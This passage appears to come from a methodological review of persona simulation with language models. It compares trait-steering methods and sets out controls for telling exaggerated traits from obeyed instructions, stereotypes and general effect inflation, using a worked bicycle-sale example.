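Wei and colleagues tested IRIS mainly on Llama-3-8B, with GPT-4o as the judge. For each trait they added the ratings for its two ends, so an agent that was as extreme as possible in every answer would score 10:

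| Method | Average score | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Simple persona prompt | 8.39 | 0.96 |
| Earlier neuron method, NPTI | 9.43 | 0.49 |
| IRIS | 9.59 | 0.30 |
| Fine-tuning | 9.61 | 0.49 |

Wei and colleagues count a high average and a low variance as success. IRIS uses information about the situation to find the neurons that will make the agent express the trait fully there, which makes the agent more uniform across situations. A realistic extravert would go quiet at a funeral, which would lower the average and raise the variance. The simple persona prompt had the lowest average and the highest variance of the four methods, but its agents may well have behaved the most like people.

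*PERSONA* (2026) scored 9.60 on the same test by adding and subtracting steering vectors for different traits, and it adjusts the mixture as a conversation proceeds. It also won up to 91 per cent of comparisons on a test of adaptation that its developers designed.

In *Beyond Static Persona Consistency*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues separate a character's lasting identity from its psychological state, which changes with the character's experiences and includes stress that builds up over time. A patient character could then lose its temper after a long series of insults without becoming an impatient character. Most other methods use only the current situation, so they would treat the first insult and the twentieth alike.

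### From internal features to behaviour

*From Representations to Behaviors* (July 2026) traces a trait from a model's internal activity to its performance on social tasks. It first compares high-trait and low-trait answers to the same situation, then combines these differences across many situations to find internal features that might represent the trait. Next, it strengthens or weakens those features in new situations and checks that the trait rises and falls while the answers still make sense and follow instructions. Finally, it applies the same changes during broader social tasks to see whether the model's performance changes too.

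Comparing answers within one situation is a good way to separate a trait from the topic of conversation. Wei and colleagues found that the neurons for one trait differed between some topics as much as the neurons for different traits did. But they compared how often the neurons were active overall, so part of the difference may reflect the topic itself. The last step also goes beyond questionnaires and ratings of style, which is where many personas have failed.

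However, combining many situations favours features that work in all of them, so it would tend to miss whatever makes a person show anxiety at home and hide it at work. To look for that, researchers could compare the model's activity when it plays one anxious persona in situations where anxious people show their nerves and in situations where they hide them. If strengthening the resulting feature made the salesperson calm with customers but left the same character anxious at home, the model would have something that works like restraint.

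## Telling an exaggerated trait from an obeyed instruction

Suppose a researcher finds that each step in unkindness raises an agent's price for the bicycle twice as much as it raises a person's. She has matched the dose and checked that the persona took hold. The agent may still not have an exaggerated trait, because at least five other explanations would produce the same steep slope:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
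|---|---|
| The agent obeys an instruction | Large effects on behaviour that the prompt mentions, small ones elsewhere |
| The agent plays a stereotype | Effects on anything people associate with the character, sometimes in the wrong direction |
| Simulated participants exaggerate effects in general | Changes in the situation have exaggerated effects too |
| The persona contains only one motive | Adding other motives makes the slope shallower |
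| The persona changes more than the trait | Choices unrelated to the trait change as well |

Several of them can be true of the same experiment.

### Obeying the prompt

If a manager tells a shop assistant to refuse all discounts, the refusals don't show that the assistant is stingy. Similarly, if an agent's prompt calls it "very uncooperative" and it then refuses to cooperate, it may be obeying an instruction rather than showing an exaggerated trait.

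In August 2026, researchers repeated several classic psychology experiments with language models, mostly gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. In one experiment, another participant asked the agent for a favour that would leave the agent worse off. In some runs, the participant had already done the agent a favour. Agents with a warm and cooperative persona always agreed, while agents with a skeptical and independent-minded persona almost never did. The earlier favour made no difference with either persona, so the experiment measured only the persona's effect.

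The researchers treat all their persona results as effects of an instruction rather than of agreeableness. Each persona was a single sentence, and they had not checked that the sentence produced the trait. The wording also overlapped with the behaviour they measured. The disagreeable agents' prompt described them as comfortable disagreeing with others, and one test was whether an agent would disagree with a group that gave an obviously wrong answer.

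Deleting the words that overlap between a persona and a question shows how much they affect the answer. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) built personas from respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies, a large political survey. The respondents had rated parties, politicians and groups from 0 to 100. A rating of 90 or more became a sentence such as "You love Democrats", and a rating of 10 or less became a sentence about hating the party, politician or group. The personas also stated each respondent's party, 2020 vote, general ideology, background and interests. GPT-4o mini then rated both parties in each respondent's place.

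The gap between the agents' ratings of their own party and the other one was 15 points wider than among the respondents. Deleting only the sentences about love and hate reduced the gap to the human level. It did not change whom the agents said they would follow on social media, or whether they called members of each party honest or selfish. Those answers became less partisan only when Michailidis and colleagues also deleted the sentence that stated the agent's party. Each sentence mainly affected the answers closest to it in meaning, as we would expect if the agents were obeying instructions.

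The 500 agents then used a simulated version of Twitter. With full personas, almost none followed anyone from the other party, whereas 21.5 per cent of the links in a real network of American legislators cross party lines. Deleting the political sentences from the agents' public profiles changed little, but deleting them from the private prompts as well brought the share of cross-party links close to the legislators' figure. No single version of the personas matched all the human figures. The pattern was similar in three other models, including GPT-5.4 mini.

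Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the sentences have too much influence because a survey records what people think but not how much they care. Someone who rates a party at 5 for a pollster may not think about it again for a month, but an agent with the corresponding sentence in its prompt receives it before every decision. The same could happen with trait questionnaires, whose answers researchers also turn into permanent descriptions.

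### Playing a stereotype

Obedience does not explain all of these results. The prompts never mentioned whether members of the other party were honest, generous or selfish, yet agents with full personas almost always gave their own side every good quality and the other side every bad one. The model must have inferred these opinions from the party label.

In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) proposed an early measure of such caricature. They had GPT-4 write online comments as 15 kinds of person, such as a conservative or a woman, on topics such as health or abortion. They called a comment a caricature if a program could tell it from a comment by an unspecified "person" and if it contained more of what is typical of the character, and less about the topic, than a sensible reply would.

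For the second condition, they collected two sets of comparison texts, one by an unspecified person on the topic and one by the character on no topic at all. The words that distinguished the two sets gave them a scale from topic to character, on which they could place any comment:

exaggeration = (position of the character's comments on the topic − position of a person's comments on the topic) / (position of the character's comments on no topic − position of a person's comments on the topic)

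An unkind seller would score 0 if its messages about the bicycle read like any other seller's, and 1 if they read like what an unkind character writes when it has nothing to discuss.

GPT-4's comments were recognisable for all 15 characters. Exaggeration was greatest for broad, uncontroversial topics and smallest for specific questions. The nonbinary character, for instance, wrote mainly about identity when asked about computers and electronics. If traits work the same way, a bargaining task described in one line will produce more caricature than one that describes the product, buyer and history in detail.

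This measure compares the model only with itself. A real person might also bring up their identity when asked about computers, and without human comments nobody can tell whether the model does so too often. The measure can also miss stereotypes. The woman character had one of the lowest scores, even though one comment written in her name, with no set topic, praised a new vacuum cleaner. *Shachi* (2025), a framework for building simulations, later reran the test with GPT-3.5 to see whether it could reproduce the original scores, again without any human text. Michailidis and colleagues' 15-point gap is more informative because it comes from the answers of the people the agents were playing. But they had no such figures for the judgments about honesty and selfishness.

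When the popular image of a trait is wrong, an exaggerated trait should change behaviour in the same direction as in people, only further, while a stereotype can change it in the opposite direction. In the obedience story, for example, agreeable characters refused to give shocks, although agreeable people gave stronger ones. Researchers should therefore include at least one behaviour that most people would predict wrongly from the trait.

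### Larger effects and less variety in general

An agent may respond strongly to its persona because models respond strongly to everything in an experiment. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) used GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 to repeat 156 published psychology and management experiments in which participants responded to written scenarios. Depending on the model, 73 to 81 per cent of the main effects replicated, as did 46 to 63 per cent of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. The models' effects were two to three times as large as people's. Where the original study had found no effect, the models produced a significant one in 68 to 83 per cent of cases.

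A high replication rate can hide such exaggeration. In *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication*, Yeykelis, Pichai and colleagues (2024) tested 133 findings about media and marketing and reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects, or 68 per cent with interactions included. Their standard would count an effect as reproduced even if it were three times too large.

Lack of variety in the model's answers could explain the whole excess that Cui and colleagues found. They measured effects with Fisher's Z, which is calculated from the correlation and, like Cohen's d, grows when other sources of variation shrink. Suppose a cause correlates at 0.20 with people's answers and moves the model's answers by the same amount. If all other variation in the model's answers has half the standard deviation it has in people's, the correlation rises to 0.38 and Z almost doubles. If the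 standard deviation is a third of people's, the correlation rises to 0.52 and Z almost triples.

Models' answers usually vary less than people's. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared the two in four public datasets. For the typical question, the standard deviation of the models' answers was 0.63, 0.58 and 0.49 times that of people's answers in three datasets, and 0.99 times in the fourth, a political survey. After Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on people's earlier answers, this ratio rose from 0.63 to 0.93, but the model became worse at predicting how particular people would answer particular questions.

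Low variation is less likely to explain the results of another large comparison, which Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues published in *Nature*. They asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 American survey experiments with almost 120,000 participants. According to the economist Steve Bickley, the model ranked the treatments well but estimated their effects at about twice the real size. Lower variation in answers does not by itself increase the difference between two averages, so if the doubling is in the survey's own units, the model did exaggerate the effects.

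But not every model exaggerates. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, used an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Some of them also saw a label with an AI system's verdict on each headline. Three models gave ratings in these people's place, from prompts that stated each person's politics and, where known, details such as age and education:

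| | Rating advantage of own side's headlines over the other side's | Variance explained by seeing the AI verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.50 | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 0.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.18 | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | about 0 | 16.8% |

GPT-5.2, by far the strongest of the three, was close to people on both measures. Llama 3.2, a very small model, did not favour its own side's headlines but reacted far more strongly to the verdicts than people did. No model exaggerated people's preference for their own side, but two exaggerated how much the verdicts' effect on ratings depended on political identity, the main part of the persona. This dependence explained about 0.8 per cent of the variance in Gemma's ratings and 1.1 per cent in Llama's, compared with 0.2 per cent in people's.

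This general exaggeration is a baseline for judging persona effects. Selfishness changed the proposals of Ferraz and colleagues' agents 1.34 to 2.28 times as much as people's, and the rough estimate from Suchecki and Florès's survey personas was 1.6 to 1.8. Only the 2.28 exceeds the factor of about two in the *Nature* study, and it overstates the agents' slope because selfishness varied more among them than among people. None exceeds the range of two to three that Cui and colleagues found. The tasks and models differ too much for an exact comparison, but these figures give little sign that agents exaggerate traits more than they exaggerate other influences.

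A better test would measure both in the same task:

trait-specific amplification = slope ratio for the trait / slope ratio for a change in the situation

Suppose that unkindness affects the price twice as much in agents as in people. Dividing this ratio by the same ratio for a scratch on the frame shows whether the excess is specific to the trait. If the scratch lowers the price by $10 among people and $20 among agents, the result is 2 / 2 = 1, and the agents overreact to information in general. If the scratch lowers the price by $10 in both groups, the result is 2 / 1 = 2, and the excess is specific to the trait. The jersey dispute suggests that this comparison matters, since being the buyer or the seller also had a much larger effect on Claude and GPT-4o mini than on people.

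### One motive instead of many

An unkind person selling a bicycle may still have reasons to hold back, such as needing the money by Friday, disliking arguments or worrying about a bad review. An agent described only as unkind has no stated reason to do so. If this is why its slope is steep, adding other motives to its description should make the slope shallower. There is some evidence for this. GPT-4o's questionnaire scores became less extreme when Serapio-García and colleagues set all five traits at once instead of one.

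Researchers disagree about how much richer personas help. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, found that more detailed profiles made simulated personalities more realistic, though with diminishing returns. They looked at whether personalities were stable and recognisable and whether a simulated population resembled a human one. Ahn and colleagues used a stricter standard, which was whether a model could predict how each person's answer differed from the average answer to the same question. In Peng and colleagues' data, GPT-4.1 explained this share of those differences:

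| Persona | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Empty | 0.10% |
| Age, education and similar facts | 2.19% |
| Full record of earlier surveys | 4.44% |

Other models with full personas, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, explained between 2.19 and 3.44 per cent. These figures are not low mainly because people answer inconsistently. In a related dataset, people answered the same questions about four weeks apart, and 61 per cent of the variance in their differences from the average was stable. Nearly all of this stable variance was specific to particular questions, such as one person's unusual liking for jazz, and only a tenth reflected a general tendency to answer higher or lower than others. The model recovered about a tenth of the question-specific part.

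The survey records contained more information than GPT-4.1 used. A simple regression on the same records explained 9.0 per cent of the differences, although it had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to each question.

These results are about accuracy, and a persona can become more accurate without its trait slope getting shallower. Michailidis and colleagues came closer to testing the slope when they added "You love soccer" to half of their personas and "You hate soccer" to the other half. Political division stayed the same, but feelings about soccer are no reason to be less partisan, so the test shows only that unrelated detail does not weaken a trait. A useful addition to the unkind seller's prompt would give the seller a reason to be less unkind, for example "You want your neighbours to think well of you."

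Such additions should come from real people's answers. According to *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025), model-written descriptions become more positive and more subjective as researchers ask for more detail, which helps explain why they skew simulation results. A researcher who let a model fill in the unkind seller's life might get a shallower slope only because the text had become more cheerful.

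### Changing more than the trait

A persona can also alter choices that the trait should not affect. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, gave models a persona that either liked or disliked risk and asked which of two phone cases it would use. The cases were identical except that one was bright orange and the other dull grey. Changing the persona's attitude to risk changed the choice of colour.

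That is not necessarily a mistake, because the prompt left the colour preference open and adventurous people may like bright colours. Ren and colleagues therefore added a sentence to the persona, either giving the person a colour preference or specifying that they had none. They did the same for other pairs of attributes, such as patience and a liking for sound effects, in 477 invented decision problems. They counted a choice as affected if changing the persona shifted its probability by more than 15 percentage points.

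In five open models, between 38 and 76 per cent of the problems were affected with a stated lack of preference, compared with at most 3.6 per cent with a stated preference. Ren and colleagues call this difference the neutrality gap. Models counted as neutral if they chose in the same way whatever the persona's attitude to risk, even if they did not choose each colour half the time. Longer backstories helped little, leaving 41 to 71 per cent of the problems affected.

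In another test, the persona chose between two investment funds, one with volatile returns and one with stable returns. The prompt stated that the persona had no colour preference and that the brochure colours were random. Changing the persona from cautious to risk-seeking raised the probability of choosing the volatile fund by 95 percentage points when that fund had the bright brochure, and by 69.5 points when the stable fund had it. Giving the volatile fund the bright brochure therefore made the apparent effect of the trait more than a third larger. These figures are averages across five models, of which three showed large differences between the two colour arrangements and two showed almost none.

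The usual manipulation checks would have missed the problem. Qwen3-32B and Gemma-2-27B correctly reported at least 97 per cent of the time that the person had no colour preference, but the brochures influenced their choices.

Ren and colleagues traced the influence to attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier text. While comparing the two options, the models drew directly on the description of the person's attitude to risk, even when that attitude was irrelevant. Blocking this connection reduced the unwanted changes by 72 to 88 per cent. But it also almost eliminated the models' response to the persona in decisions that did involve risk, so the connection cannot simply be removed.

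No people took part, so the study cannot show that agents spread a trait more widely than people do, but it does show how a slope can become too steep. An unkind prompt might also make the seller more patient, more confident or less worried about losing the sale, and each change would raise the price. To detect this, a researcher can add a few choices that should be unrelated to kindness, such as which of two equally good couriers delivers the bicycle. The human sellers should be given these choices too, since a trait may also have unexpected associations in people.

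### Whether an obeyed description can count as a trait

Psychologists cannot observe agreeableness directly, so they infer it from regularities in what people say and do. If an agent behaves agreeably on many occasions because its prompt describes an agreeable person, following that description may be all there is to the agent's agreeableness. On this view, requiring a real trait behind the behaviour holds agents to a stricter standard than psychologists apply to people.

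The usual definition of a trait supports this reply. A trait is a tendency that recurs and differs between individuals, regardless of where it came from. Many people are polite because their parents kept telling them to be, and we still call them polite. A company that deploys a purchasing agent also has little reason to care whether the agent is firm by disposition or because it was told to be, as long as it is firm when it should be.

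However, a human trait predicts behaviour that nobody has listed in advance. Someone who scores as agreeable on a questionnaire may give up a train seat months later without being told to. Some psychologists explain such behaviour by a stable network of goals, expectations and values, which can make the same person generous with friends but guarded with strangers. A persona description that affects only the behaviour it names does not give an agent such a network.

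Deng, Li and colleagues built a system on this theory in *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (2026). A model first summarises a person's dispositions without seeing the task, then works out how the situation would affect that person, and then decides. With four models, this method came closer to published human results than longer descriptions or ordinary step-by-step reasoning did. The comparison covered average results from two groups of experiments, so it does not show that the agents had individual traits. But it suggests that how a model gets from a description to a decision matters, as well as what the description contains.

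The reply is therefore reasonable for an agent whose persona also affects behaviour the prompt doesn't mention, in situations where the trait is relevant. It is much weaker for an agent that only acts out what its prompt says. The reply also leaves the problem of measuring amplification unsolved. If obeying the prompt counts as having the trait, a model that follows instructions more closely has more of the trait from the same text, and a researcher can make the slope steeper by wording the prompt more bluntly.

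### Five controls

Extra prompts can narrow down the possible explanations for a steep slope. It makes sense to start with the prompt that could end the study soonest.

The first control is a pair of irrelevant personas of the same length as the real ones, such as a seller who likes gardening and one who likes photography. If these two sellers' prices differ nearly as much as those of the kind and unkind sellers, the effect has little to do with kindness. Comparing these two sellers with one that has no persona shows the effect of having any persona.

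Next, the researcher rewrites the kind and unkind personas without any word that applies to the outcome. For the bicycle sale, this excludes "cooperative", "generous", "stingy" and "selfish", and anything about deals or money. The new texts can describe how the person treats waiters, neighbours and animals. The personas should lose much of their effect on the sale if the agent was obeying an instruction, but still affect it if the agent was showing a trait.

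The two descriptions should then sound equally positive, because "unkind" is an insult as well as a description, and neutral wording removed part of the effect on GPT-4o's bargaining. To check this, people can rate how positive each text sounds without knowing which trait it is meant to produce. Each rewritten pair must also differ as much in measured kindness as the original pair.

Fourth, the researcher can set kindness at five or more levels and see whether the price changes gradually or jumps between two neighbouring levels, as GPT-4.1's and GPT-5.1's offers did in the ultimatum game. A jump suggests that the model has turned the description into a rule. She should look at each model and each persona text separately, because averaging can hide the jumps.

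Finally, some agents receive a direct instruction and no persona, for example "Ask for a high price and concede slowly." These invented results show how the price gaps might look, with people equally far apart in kindness for comparison:

| Sellers compared | Gap in average price |
|---|---|
| People, kind and unkind | $8 |
| Agents, original kind and unkind adjectives | $20 |
| Agents, gardening and photography | $1 |
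| Agents, no words related to the sale | $14 |
| Agents, no words related to the sale and equally pleasant texts | $10 |
| Agents, direct instructions to ask for a low or a high price | $19 |

The slope ratio is 2.5 with the original adjectives but 1.25 with the most careful wording. Half of the original gap depended on words that named the outcome or sounded unpleasant. The direct instructions produced almost the same gap as the original adjectives. This suggests that the agents may have obeyed the adjectives as instructions, but it isn't conclusive, because two different causes can have effects of the same size.

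Giving the agent a second task can separate an exaggerated trait from an obeyed instruction. An unkind persona gives an agent a reason to be rude to a customer who bought the wrong size, but an instruction about prices does not. How an agent negotiates can also help. For example, Keluskar and colleagues' unkind GPT-4o agents moved away from their opening offers more often than ordinary agents told never to accept an offer did.
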